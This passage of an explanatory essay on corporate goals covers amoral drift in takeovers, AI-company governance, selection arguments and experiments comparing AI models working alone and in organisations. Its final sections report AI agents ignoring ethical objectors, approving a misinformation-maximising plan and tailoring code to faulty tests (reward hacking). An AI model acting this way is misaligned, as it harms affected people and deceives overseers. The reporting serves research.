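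Externalities damage the agreement much more. A tax equal to the harm would restore it, but governments often don't impose one. In a 1970 article, the economist Milton Friedman argued that companies should nevertheless concentrate on making money within the rules of society. If shareholders care about wetlands, the firm can pay them a higher dividend and each can give as much to wetlands as they like. This works because giving money away can be separated from the firm's business, and shareholders can do it as well as the firm can.

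Many harms are not separable in this way. DuPont's shareholders can't cheaply collect the plastic waste that the company releases. Walmart shareholders who worry about mass shootings might achieve more by stopping its shops from selling high-capacity magazines than by spending the profits on a campaign for gun control. In such cases, shareholders disagree about what the firm should do, and maximising profit favours those who care less about the harm at the expense of the others.

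### A bid that shareholders would have voted down

A vote would settle such a disagreement, but the side that would win it can still lose control of the firm in a takeover. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) uses a simple model to show how this can happen. Suppose a company has a million shares and must choose between two plans.

| Plan | Profit per share | Damage to outsiders per share | Profit minus damage |
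|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | £100 | £0 | £100 |
| Dirty | £150 | £60 | £90 |

Each shareholder puts some weight λ, between 0 and 1, on the damage. A shareholder votes for the clean plan if

100 > 150 − 60λ, or λ > 5/6.

That is a demanding standard. A shareholder who counts a pound of harm to strangers as equal to losing 80p of her own would still vote for the dirty plan, since 150 − 48 = 102, which is more than the £100 she would get from the clean plan. The threshold falls as the damage grows. If the damage were £200 per share, a weight above a quarter would be enough for her to vote for the clean plan. But suppose nearly all the shareholders have weights above 5/6, so the board intends to choose the clean plan and the shares trade at £100.

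A bidder who cares only about money now offers £120 per share. He'll buy whatever people sell him, and he announces that if he gets more than half the shares, he'll force the remaining shareholders to sell at £110.

| | If the bid fails | If the bid succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A shareholder who sells gets | £120, and can buy the share back for £100 | £120 |
| A shareholder who refuses has | A share worth £100 | £110 |

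Selling brings a shareholder more money whatever the others do. Hart and Zingales assume that people count damage against such a gain only when they feel responsible for it. In a vote, she should decide as if her vote will settle the matter, since otherwise it makes no difference. But when she decides whether to sell her shares, she knows that the bid will almost certainly succeed or fail regardless of her choice. If she has one chance in 10,000 of being decisive, then even if she gives the damage full weight, it counts for only £60/10,000, or 0.6p per share, while selling gains her at least £10. So everybody sells, the bidder makes £30 a share, and the firm adopts a plan that nearly all its shareholders would have rejected. Hart and Zingales call the resulting tendency of public companies to neglect the harm they do *amoral drift*.

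The bidder's promise to buy any shares he is offered matters because a bid that takes effect only if more than half the shares come in has two possible outcomes. If shareholders expect the bid to succeed, they will sell and it succeeds, but if they all expect it to fail, nobody needs to sell and it fails.

Such a takeover doesn't give the firm a goal that none of its members has, because the bidder becomes the owner, he wants the money, and the firm does what he wants. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, says that the threat of a bid will lead boards that want to keep control to adopt profitable but dirty strategies, so that no bidder has anything to gain. A firm might then pollute even if neither its shareholders nor its directors care about the extra profit. The directors' wish to stay in office would explain it, much as a bonus can explain why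 managers pursue sales.

### Why the reverse takeover doesn't pay

A rich person who bought a dirty company to clean it up would lose money. Its shares trade at £150, so she would have to pay at least that much for shares worth £100 under the clean plan. She would lose at least £50 a share to prevent £60 of damage. Everyone who cares about the damage would prefer somebody else to bear that loss.

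Yet a person who put full weight on the damage would think it reasonable to pay £50 to prevent £60 of it. Hart and Zingales need their account of responsibility to explain why she doesn't bid. They compare her to someone who picks up her own litter but walks past other people's. If she owned the company, she would feel responsible and choose the clean plan. Until she does, the pollution isn't her doing, and she expects no lasting satisfaction from having stopped it.

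Hart and Zingales admit that this assumption matters, and note that a 2007 model by David Baron, in which people do enjoy doing good, gives the opposite result: bidders with a conscience buy dirty companies and clean them up. In support of their own view, they cite an experiment in which half the participants preferred to avoid deciding whether to share money. In another, between 10% and 25% of households didn't answer the door when they knew a fund-raiser might be calling. People seem to avoid moral choices, but neither experiment involved buying or selling a company.

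Hart and Zingales also consider two other views of morality. A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, would feel guilty about damage she could have prevented. If her guilt is proportional to the fraction α of the shares she already owns, she will bid when 50 < 60αλ. Even with λ = 1, she would need to own more than five-sixths of the company, and she could then change its plan without a takeover. This result depends heavily on the assumption that guilt is proportional to ownership. Hart and Zingales assume this so that concern about the damage doesn't swamp a small shareholder's profit, but many people feel guilt far out of proportion to their stake.

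A follower of Kant, who acts only on principles that everyone could follow, would refuse to sell to the polluting bidder if £20 < £60λ, or λ is above a third. If such people held half the shares, they would defeat the bid. Hart and Zingales reply that such people would also never shirk at work or sell an overpriced car, so most of economics would need rewriting.

The law has weakened amoral drift too. Courts in Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, have made it hard for a bidder to pay reluctant shareholders much less than the original offer. If holdouts also got £120, a shareholder who expected the bid to succeed would lose nothing by refusing to sell. Boards can also adopt *poison pills*, which make a hostile takeover ruinously expensive unless the board withdraws them. In practice, the bidder then has to win a vote, and shareholders with moral objections can vote against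 him. Hart and Zingales think the drift may be less serious than it once was, but they expect some of it to continue because many directors and fund managers believe, wrongly in their view, that the law requires them to maximise market value.

Some evidence fits this. In their later paper, Hart and Zingales cite studies that found that privately held companies curb pollution more than publicly traded ones do, and that privately held wine producers pursue what their main owners want rather than profit. But private companies differ from public ones in other ways, so takeovers and beliefs about the law may not explain these findings.

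A founder who wants the clean plan to outlast her can keep most of the votes while selling most of the shares, write the mission into the company's charter, or give board seats to like-minded people who will choose their own successors. Hart and Zingales doubt that a charter will achieve much, because courts rarely second-guess a board's business decisions. They also warn that a board nobody can remove may be incompetent.

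### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop some of the most capable AI models, have between them tried all these options. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for everyone's benefit, and later set up for-profit subsidiaries to raise money. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Both are now *public benefit corporations*, whose directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects.

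In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain the purpose of a public benefit corporation. Musk offered so much more than Twitter seemed to be worth that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. A public benefit corporation can consider other factors.

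*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that these companies guarded against the wrong people by weakening their shareholders' control while paying employees and computing suppliers partly in shares. It calls these employees and suppliers *superstakeholders* because they want profits as shareholders do and can also cripple the company by leaving. An employee on a fixed salary has reason to prefer a stable employer, but one whose shares might be worth millions has reason to favour a riskier and more profitable strategy. Skilled AI researchers also have less to fear from that risk because they can easily find another job.

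The main evidence comes from OpenAI, where the nonprofit's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered jobs to all 770 employees, and about 700 of them threatened to accept. The board reinstated him within days, even though nobody had made a takeover bid and the directors owed shareholders no duty to maximise profit. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

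*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* acknowledges that its account of the employees' motives is partly speculation. The employees had money at stake, since outside investors had been about to buy shares from them and were now considering whether OpenAI was worth anything. But they may also have trusted Altman more than the board, or believed that OpenAI could do more good with him in charge. Any of these motives could explain their threat to leave.

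The chapter suggests making part of employees' pay depend on safety. This would run into the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom identified, because people will work towards whatever the company can measure, and the worst risks may appear only years after the shares have been paid out. Another proposal is a low-interest loan that turns into shares if the company abandons its mission, so that the existing owners would lose part of the firm. There may not be enough lenders willing to accept less interest for the sake of the mission.

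Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, agree that people appointed to protect a mission may do too little, but argue that they may also do too much. Neither investors nor anyone else can hold these guardians to account, and they aren't rewarded for choosing well, so they may harm both the investors and the mission.

Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The arrangement worked quietly for about two decades. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold their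 Unilever investments, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever responded by giving the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream there permanently, so the directors' decision led to the opposite of what they had wanted.

Fried and Reiter think much the same happened at OpenAI. When the board dismissed Altman, it nearly wiped out the investors, and some of the researchers who reportedly cared most about safety later left to start competing companies, so the attempt may have made OpenAI less safe. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that two cases are not many, and Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes they discuss. It is hard to know what OpenAI would have done if the board had never acted. Still, the two cases undermine the idea that a company will pursue its mission as long as it shields the mission's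 guardians from investors.

The two companies now work differently. Since OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has appointed every director of the public benefit corporation. According to Fried and Reiter, a foundation committee can also block anything the corporation does that bears on safety and security, and the directors must ignore investors' interests on such matters. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that OpenAI filed confidential papers for a stock market listing in June 2026 but said it had not decided when to go ahead.

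Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic 2026), or about $93.5 billion in total. An independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the company's directors. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on certain other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Fried and Reiter, writing before the listing, emphasise a "kill switch" that lets a large enough majority of stockholders dissolve the trust and remove its directors. They think this makes a disaster like the one at Ben & Jerry's much less likely, but it also makes the trust less able to resist investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the listing documents as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

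With these arrangements, a bidder could not take control of either company just by persuading ordinary investors to sell. Pressure from employees is harder to prevent, and listing may increase or reduce it. Anthropic's employees can now see every day how investors react to the company's decisions. But *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that they could also sell 10% of their shares when trading began, and an employee who has sold shares and bought a house has less to lose from a cautious decision.

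These structures offer even less protection against competitors. Fried and Reiter point out that if a company with guardians gives up a profitable opportunity for the sake of its mission, a company without them can take it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's documents as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its AI research, and that it won't slow down development unless the whole industry does.

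### What competition does to a clean firm

Hart and Zingales show that competition can make shareholders more willing to vote for the clean plan, though people often say it drives out good behaviour. Suppose the company in their example can make up to five million units, at £40 each by the dirty method or £50 by the clean one. At a price of £70, it earns £150 million by the dirty method or £100 million by the clean one, as before. The dirty method does £60 million of damage however many units the company produces.

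Now suppose that dirty competitors push the price down to £45. The clean method would lose money on every unit, so the clean choice is to close the company and earn nothing. The dirty method earns 5 × 5 = £25 million. Shareholders therefore give up £25 million by choosing clean, instead of £50 million, and the weight they must put on the damage to prefer clean falls from 5/6 to 25/60 = 5/12. A shareholder with a weight of 1/2 would vote dirty at a price of £70 but clean at £45.

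Hart and Zingales list several reasons why shareholders might not close a dirty company. Managers and workers want to keep their jobs, and people may care less about strangers as they get poorer. Closing may also achieve nothing if a dirty competitor would take over the company's customers and do the same damage. If the shareholders do vote to close, those who cared about more than money leave the industry. Someone who visits a year later will find only dirty firms and may wrongly conclude that shareholders care only about money.

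### Survival as a substitute for planning

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian doubted that businesspeople could maximise profit, because they can't know in advance which action will be the most profitable. But firms that make losses eventually close, so the survivors tend to be those that happened to do something suitable. They only need to have made enough profit to stay in business, not as much as possible.

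Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon everybody still moving is on that road, and an observer might credit them with foresight. If the petrol stations moved to another road, a different group of travellers would be the ones still moving, although nobody had changed route. An economist who knew which road had petrol could predict the traffic without knowing the travellers' reasons.

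Friedman used a similar argument in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) to defend the usual assumption that firms maximise profit. He argued that a business will prosper and grow if its decisions happen to resemble profit maximisation, whether they come from habit, guesswork or calculation. Other businesses will lose money and survive only if someone keeps putting more in. He concluded that economists can predict what firms do by treating them as if they maximised profit.

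Sidney Winter raised several objections to this argument in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964) and later work. One is that competition rewards a firm's behavior regardless of the rule behind it, although the firm's future behavior depends on that rule. A bakery might always bake 500 loaves a day because its founder liked round numbers. If 500 is the most profitable number, the bakery will do as well as a competitor that calculates its most profitable output every morning. If the price of flour then doubles and the most profitable number falls to 350, the bakery will still bake 500. A firm's survival in stable conditions is therefore weak evidence of how it will adjust when conditions change, which we need to know to identify its effective goal.

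The argument also assumes that profitable firms grow at the expense of the others. A well-run restaurant whose owner is happy with twelve tables leaves plenty of customers for its badly run neighbours. A large firm may be wasteful and still undercut a small, careful one because it can buy in bulk. Competition can only select among methods that somebody has tried, so the surviving methods may all be far from the best possible one. Competition can still have an effect, but it may take a long time and favour firms that are merely better than their rivals.

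### Why the best firm for its owners may not last

In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (1999), Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed that, under uncertainty, a firm that pays its owners as much as possible is certain to fail eventually, while some firms that pay less have a chance of surviving for ever.

For example, suppose a firm starts with £3 million in cash. Each year it has a 60% chance of gaining £1 million and a 40% chance of losing £1 million, and it fails if the cash runs out. Its owners value a pound next year at 95p today and want to maximise the expected present value of their dividends. They do best to keep £3 million in the firm and pay themselves everything above that. Keeping a fourth million would make failure less likely, but not by enough to justify delaying the dividend.

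These dividends are worth about £3.7 million to the owners at the start. But the firm never starts a year with more than £3 million, so three bad years in a row will ruin it, however well it has done before. Such a run will eventually happen, and the firm has about a 7% chance of lasting 50 years and less than a 0.5% chance of lasting a century.

A more cautious firm with the same prospects pays a dividend of £100,000 every year, half its average profit, and keeps the rest. Its reserves tend to grow, which makes a run of bad years less dangerous, and it has at least a 45% chance of never failing. Its dividends are worth at most £1.9 million to owners who value next year's pound at 95p. If a thousand firms of each kind started today, probably only four or five of those that served their owners best would remain after a century, compared with at least 450 of the cautious ones. Dutta and Radner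 concluded that eventually almost all the surviving firms will be ones that did not maximise profit in this sense.

The owners of the short-lived firms didn't necessarily make a mistake. They received dividends, which they can use to start new firms. If enough of them do, a market may be full of young firms that maximise dividends, even though almost none of the old firms do.

Takeovers also work against the cautious firms. One of them is worth at most £1.9 million to its shareholders at the start, but £3.7 million to a bidder who would pay out everything above £3 million. The bidder can offer £2.5 million and still make a large profit. The gap widens as the firm saves, since a bidder could pay himself most of the accumulated cash on the first day. Takeovers therefore tend to remove the firms best at surviving, unless poison pills or a founder's extra votes protect them. So the market does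 not impose a single objective on firms.

### A goal of the firm or a result across many firms

A trait can help firms survive without being one of their goals. The travellers from Chicago are not trying to find petrol, because nothing in the story implies that they would look for another road with petrol stations if their road closed.

The cautious firm may be aiming at security, or it may just be following a dividend rule that its founder made after living through a slump and that nobody has changed since. If inflation makes the reserves nearly worthless and the directors just keep paying the usual £100,000 dividend, the firm has a useful habit but no goal of security. If they move the money into land and foreign currency, cut the dividend and arrange an emergency loan, security is a good description of what the firm pursues. Both firms might last a hundred years, so we can't tell from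 their age which one has the goal.

Competition may still help explain why goals are common. When conditions keep changing, a firm that adjusts will usually outlast one that relies on a lucky habit, so a market might fill up with firms that really do pursue profit or security. Even then, survival would explain which firms are in the market, but not how any of them came to have its goal. The philosopher Elliott Sober made a similar point about biology in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) by imagining a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The entrance test explains why everyone in the room can read that well, but we have to ask about a particular child's parents and teachers to learn how she came to read. To learn how a firm came to have its goal, we would have to look at the people and procedures that make its adjustments.

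The same reasoning applies when an entire industry does something that most people in it dislike. If every surviving AI company develops its models as fast as it can, that might be because the slower ones went out of business, because each company's leaders want to be first, or because each company would slow down only if the others did. These explanations predict different behaviour if the companies agree on a slower pace and can check that everyone keeps to it. A company that was hurrying only because of its rivals should slow down willingly, while one that wanted to be first should look for ways round the agreement.

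## What happens when the members change or the organisation does

A company may keep doing something that most people in it dislike because of its rivals, the people in charge, or the way it is organised. One way to test the last two explanations is to change either the people in charge or the organisation, keep the other the same, and see whether the behaviour changes.

Suppose all forty of Tarnside's branch managers retire in the same year and their successors open just as many accounts. The old managers' characters can't explain why the number stayed up, so the cause is probably something that didn't change, such as the ranking. This is a *replacement test*, in which the people change and the organisation stays the same. In a *reorganisation test*, head office would keep the forty managers and scrap the ranking. If the managers then stopped pushing accounts, the ranking was probably responsible.

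Real firms rarely change one thing at a time, so clean versions of either test are hard to find. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory groups, from companies whose chief executives died or fell ill, and from AI models, which experimenters can copy and rearrange.

### Traditions that outlive their founders

The psychologists R. C. Jacobs and Donald Campbell ran the classic experiment on replacing a group's members in 1961. They used an optical illusion in which a still point of light in a dark room seems to move, and asked people to say aloud how far it had moved. *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties*, by Baum, Richerson and colleagues, reports that most members of the starting group were stooges who gave exaggerated estimates, and that the real participants went along with them. The experimenters gradually replaced the stooges with new participants, and then replaced the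 earlier participants too.

The exaggeration survived several replacements after the last stooge had left, when the group was passing on an estimate that none of its members had come up with. But it shrank as more newcomers arrived, and the estimates eventually returned to normal. Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone can't keep an arbitrary tradition going, because newcomers keep drifting back towards what they would have said anyway. Karl Weick and David Gilfillan found something similar in 1971 with strategies for a group task. Their groups handed down a workable strategy but soon dropped a more complicated one.

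Baum and colleagues used the same method to study traditions that affect how much people earn. Groups of four students repeatedly chose together between a word puzzle on a red card and one on a blue card. A red puzzle paid each student 10 cents. A blue one paid 25 cents but was followed by a pause of one, two or three minutes, depending on the session. Since a puzzle took about a minute, red earned each student 10 cents a minute, while blue earned 12.5 cents with the shortest pause and only about 6 with the longest. Every twelve minutes, a new student replaced the one who had been there longest.

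With the three-minute pause, all six groups strongly preferred red by the time only one founding member remained. With the two-minute pause, most groups did too, although two later swung heavily towards blue. When blue was slightly better, the groups developed only a weak preference for it and kept changing their minds. Members sometimes explained the choice to newcomers, either correctly or incorrectly (which the researchers called mythology), and sometimes just told them what to pick.

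A tradition doesn't need a founder. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* presents evidence that new norms can emerge along chains of four people that start with short texts about dangers, such as berries that are poisonous to yellow creatures called Glerks.

These experiments show that a group's behaviour can outlast the people who started it, but they don't show a group pursuing a goal against its members' wishes. The exaggerated estimates reflected a shared belief, and the students who chose red all wanted the money. The experiments may understate how long a firm's habits last, because nobody paid Jacobs and Campbell's participants to keep exaggerating, whereas Tarnside would pay every new branch manager to keep opening accounts.

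### Managers who change employers

Researchers can't assign chief executives to companies at random, but they can study managers who move between companies. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) followed slightly over 500 top managers who had each spent at least three years at two or more large American firms. If a manager borrowed more than was usual at both firms, the pattern might be the manager's own style.

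To look for such patterns, they estimated the equation

y = α + γ + βX + λ + ε

for each kind of policy. Here y is what a firm did in a given year, for example how many companies it bought. The term α is an effect of the year, γ is a fixed effect of the firm, and βX covers conditions such as the firm's size and cash flow. The term λ is the effect of the managers, and ε is whatever remains. Bertrand and Schoar first left out λ, then added it for chief executives, and finally added it for finance chiefs and other senior managers as well. The table gives the share of the variation in y that each version explains, adjusted for the number of terms.

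| Policy or result | Firm, year and conditions | With chief executives added | With all tracked managers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital investment | 91% | 94% | 96% |
| Number of acquisitions | 25% | 28% | 36% |
| Debt | 39% | 39% | 41% |
| Dividends as a share of earnings | 65% | 71% | 72% |
| Overheads as a share of sales | 46% | 83% | 83% |
| Return on assets | 72% | 74% | 77% |

Managers' identity seems to matter a great deal for overheads and hardly at all for debt. The firm effect, in the first column of figures, includes anything about a firm that stays the same for years, which could be a settled goal, a factory that needs a lot of machinery, or a board that always hires the same sort of person. The column therefore doesn't isolate the part that belongs to the firm itself.

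The managers' part is just as hard to interpret, and Bertrand and Schoar say they are not estimating what managers cause. Suppose a board decides to grow by buying competitors and hires someone known for acquisitions. The acquisitions that follow will show up as the new manager's style, although the board had the goal first. The same problem applies to *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* (Schoar, Yeung and Zuo, 2020), which later tracked managers across firms in a similar way and found that who the manager is helps explain how exposed a firm is to risk.

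### When the chief executive dies or falls ill

*Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) compared chief executive departures that boards had probably not planned with departures that they might have planned. The unplanned departures were deaths, departures for health reasons and, in parts of the analysis, ordinary retirements. An earlier version of the paper covered 8,615 companies between 1990 and 2007, according to the researchers' summary posted by Small (2011) in *Managers Who Lack Style*.

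If chief executives impose their own tastes, an unplanned change of chief executive should be followed by unusually large changes in a firm's policy. Some successors would like debt more than their predecessors did and others less, so the average across firms might not move even though individual firms changed a lot. Fee and colleagues found no sign of this. They did find unusually large policy changes after other departures, especially where the board could probably choose from many candidates. That suggests that boards pick a person whose style suits the direction they want.

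Fee and colleagues also found that managers did not carry a style from one employer to the next, which contradicts Bertrand and Schoar. They consider the F-test, the usual statistical test, unsuitable for detecting style. The likely reason is that a firm's policies change slowly, so any five years will look different from the previous five, whoever was in charge, and the test may count that difference as the manager's effect. Bertrand and Schoar had tried to guard against this by reducing each manager's time at a firm to a single figure, and their results held up. But Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2023), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, note that Fee and colleagues could not reproduce those results in a larger sample.

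Jenter and colleagues studied 449 deaths of chief executives at American public companies between 1980 and 2012, of which 152 were sudden. On average, the share price fell by only 1.7%, relative to its expected movement, on the day a sudden death was announced. But the effect varied widely. Over four days, the price fell by at least 13% in a tenth of cases and rose by at least 11% in another tenth. Shares lost 5.9% on average when a young founder died and gained 7% when an old founder died.

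Shareholders' reactions seem to have been well informed. Over the next three years, firms in the third with the worst price reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than comparable firms, while those in the third with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often. Average profitability barely changed after sudden deaths, but profitability at individual firms rose or fell more than usual. Sales growth, dividends and cash holdings also changed more than usual.

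Fee and colleagues looked for this kind of spread and did not find it. Their result may differ partly because they combined sudden and expected deaths, 109 in all. Jenter and colleagues found no unusual spread in operating performance when the chief executive had been ill beforehand. A long illness gives the board time to arrange a smooth succession, so these deaths are a poor test of what happens when the person in charge suddenly changes.

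But even a large change in profit is weak evidence that a firm's goal has changed. A restaurant that loses its best cook may serve worse food while trying just as hard to serve good food. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) examines firms whose chief executives went into hospital but were not replaced. According to INSEAD (2020), among nearly 13,000 small and medium-sized Danish firms, a stay of five to seven days cut profitability by 7% that year. Stays by other senior executives had no similar effect. The chief executives presumably wanted the same things in hospital as they did at work, so the fall in profit reflects lost attention rather than a new objective.

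Changes in dividends or cash holdings are better evidence of a change of goal, but still weak evidence. A new chief executive may hoard cash because she values security more than her predecessor did, or because she wants the same profit but expects a recession.

When a policy survives a change at the top, the remaining staff and the board may be keeping it going. Hiring may also preserve it. If Tarnside always promotes the branch manager who opened the most accounts, each new chief executive will care about accounts as the last one did. The firm's behaviour would then persist because its members stay alike. Jacobs and Campbell's experiment avoids this problem, because their newcomers had no history with the group and gave lower estimates when alone. Ruling it out for a firm would require filling its posts at random.

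### The same people, alone and in groups

Tests of reorganisation on people mostly compare individuals with small groups. The economists Gary Charness and Matthias Sutter reviewed these experiments in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (2012) and concluded that groups choose more as standard game theory predicts than individuals do, and that individuals are more influenced by biases, limited reasoning and concern for others. Tamar Kugler, Edgar Kausel and Martin Kocher reached much the same conclusion in another review that year.

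In the ultimatum game, one side proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other side refuses, neither gets anything. Gary Bornstein and Ilan Yaniv found in 1998 that groups of three offered less than individuals and were willing to accept less. The groups may have been greedier, or they may have worked out by talking it over that the other side would be foolish to refuse.

The dictator game removes this ambiguity because the recipient has to take whatever is given, so the giver has no response to predict. Wolfgang Luhan, Martin Kocher and Matthias Sutter (2009) had the same people play it alone and in teams, which makes it a true reorganisation test. The teams gave away less than their members did alone, and the most selfish member had the strongest influence on the team's decision. An earlier experiment by Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui had found that teams were more generous, so the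 direction of the effect seems to depend on details of the design.

In Luhan and colleagues' experiment, the team's choice differs from what most of its members chose alone but moves towards what one of them wanted, so the divergence is weak. These groups are also very different from a firm, because everyone in them sees the whole problem and takes part in the same decision, whereas a firm splits a problem into pieces and gives each person one.

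### One AI model, alone and as an organisation

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, ran a reorganisation test with divided work. They define an AI organisation as several AI agents with different roles that communicate and work on a common task. An agent here is a language model given a role through written instructions. This usage leaves open whether the model, or the organisation, is an agent in the philosophers' sense.

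The main experiments used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. A single copy of the model did each task, and so did an organisation made up of copies. This comparison is cleaner than any available for human firms, because differences between identical members can't explain a difference in the results. An AI model may not have personal goals in the way a bank teller does, but its behaviour when working alone is a reasonable substitute.

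Ten of the twelve tasks asked for a consulting proposal. Shen and colleagues based them on cases in which American regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. In one, a regional bank wants a larger market share and higher profits. It is based on the case of Countrywide Financial, which allegedly achieved both through discriminatory lending. In the organisation that wrote the proposals, managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a communications director wrote the final version. To make the comparison fairer, the single copy received a list of these roles and had to simulate a discussion among them before writing anything.

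The other two tasks were to write software. One program had to recommend fifty news articles that would attract as many views as possible, from a set in which fake news tended to get more views. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so a program that minimised cost would miss patients who needed treatment.

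On average the organisations did better on the business goal and worse on ethics. For the proposals, "ethics" meant how well they followed the constitution, a published document that Anthropic trains its models to follow. An AI model did the grading, so Shen and colleagues also asked ordinary online workers, not ethicists, to rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human raters gave the organisations 0.38 and the single copies 0.72. The AI grader gave them 0.42 and 0.85, a somewhat bigger gap.

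Single copies refused tasks more often, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score, but this accounts for only part of the gap. On the original scale from 1 to 7, the single copies led by 2.92 points, and by 2.27 once Shen and colleagues had removed the refusals. In a task about increasing sales of a painkiller, for instance, single copies that wrote a proposal scored 5.16 and organisations scored 3.42.

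### How the constraint got lost

Transcripts of the agents' work suggest two reasons for the gap. One is the division of labour. A manager agent broke the task into parts, and each part went to an agent who thought about that part alone. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those who did financial projections or searched the web mostly did not. The single copies worked on the whole problem and always considered its ethics.

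On Simon's account of organisational goals, a constraint that nobody writes into any role is no longer part of the goal, even if no agent decided to drop it. In the news task, single copies usually added fixed safeguards to their programs, such as a filter for headlines in capital letters. Most of the organisations relied on a language model's predictions and had no such safeguards.

The other reason is that objections had little effect. In the consultancy, agents ignored emails that raised concerns and left the senders out of later ones. If some agents refused to take part, the rest carried on without them, so the final proposal rarely contained a refusal. In the software team, agents deferred to one another. In one run of the news task, an agent designed a strategy to recommend as much misinformation as possible and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced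 method itself, but approved the plan without mentioning the conflict. Shen and colleagues found that adding more review alone did not close the gap.

These organisations may act differently from their members without having a different goal. Losing the ethical constraint when a manager splits up the work looks like a loss of information. The sepsis task suggests another explanation that requires no new goal. The organisations tried a wider range of methods than the single copies, which mostly settled for the simplest one, and a wider search is more likely to find a very cheap program that misses patients.

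The treatment of objectors looks more like the pursuit of a goal, because when an agent's refusal blocked one way of producing the proposal, the organisation found another. Yet no agent needed to aim at silencing the objectors, since each was pursuing its role goal. An agent that has to deliver a cost analysis, for example, will write to colleagues who send useful figures and stop writing to those who don't.

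A further experiment could help separate the explanations by writing the ethical requirement into every subtask. If the gap disappeared, the organisation had probably just lost track of the requirement. If manager agents began leaving it out again, or moved the work to whichever agents took it least seriously, it would be much more natural to say that the organisation was steering towards profit.

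Shen and colleagues built 90 versions of the consultancy with 3 to 16 agents, some hierarchical and some without ranks, and the gap did not depend strongly on the structure. But the proposals became more ethical, and worse as business plans, as fewer agents were told to ignore ethics.

### Changing both at once

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model. This adds a replacement test to the reorganisation test, because the organisation stays the same while all of its members change. They fitted the equation

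score = β₁ × organisation + β₂ × new model + β₃ × organisation × new model,

along with terms for the individual consulting tasks. "Organisation" is 1 for an organisation and 0 for a single copy, and "new model" is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. So β₁ is the effect of organising the old model, and β₁ + β₃ is the effect of organising the new one. Replacing the model changes a single copy's score by β₂ and an organisation's by β₂ + β₃. For ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1, the results come out as follows.

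| Setting | Organising Opus 4.1 | Organising Opus 4.5 | Replacing the model in a single copy | Replacing the model in an organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.066 | +0.504 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.024 | +0.171 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.213 | +0.213 |

In the consultancy, the two models seemed almost equally ethical when tested as single copies, but very different when tested in organisations. The first organisation's low score came from putting those particular members into that structure, since the members behaved well on their own and the same structure with other members did nearly as well as a single copy.

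In news recommendation, by contrast, the new model improved the single copies and the organisations by the same amount, so the gap between them did not change. An organisation was still worse than one of its own members working alone.

Results for other models vary even more. Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps about as large as those of Opus 4.1. The OpenAI models that Shen and colleagues tested mostly had none. GPT-4.1 got low ethics scores both alone and in an organisation, and organisations of GPT-5-mini did badly at business because the model often failed to send emails in the right format. OpenAI did not train these models to follow Anthropic's constitution, so Shen and colleagues also graded them against OpenAI's published rules. A gap then appeared in some tasks, including the bank's, but not in most. Results vary so much among these five models that only testing a later model can show whether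 it has the gap.

### How cheating spreads

Organising agents also lets them see one another's work, which can change what they do even without divided roles. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty automatic test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the test and told them to report any task they could not complete as specified. Some agents tailored their code to the test anyway, which is a form of *reward hacking*, or earning a passing mark by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

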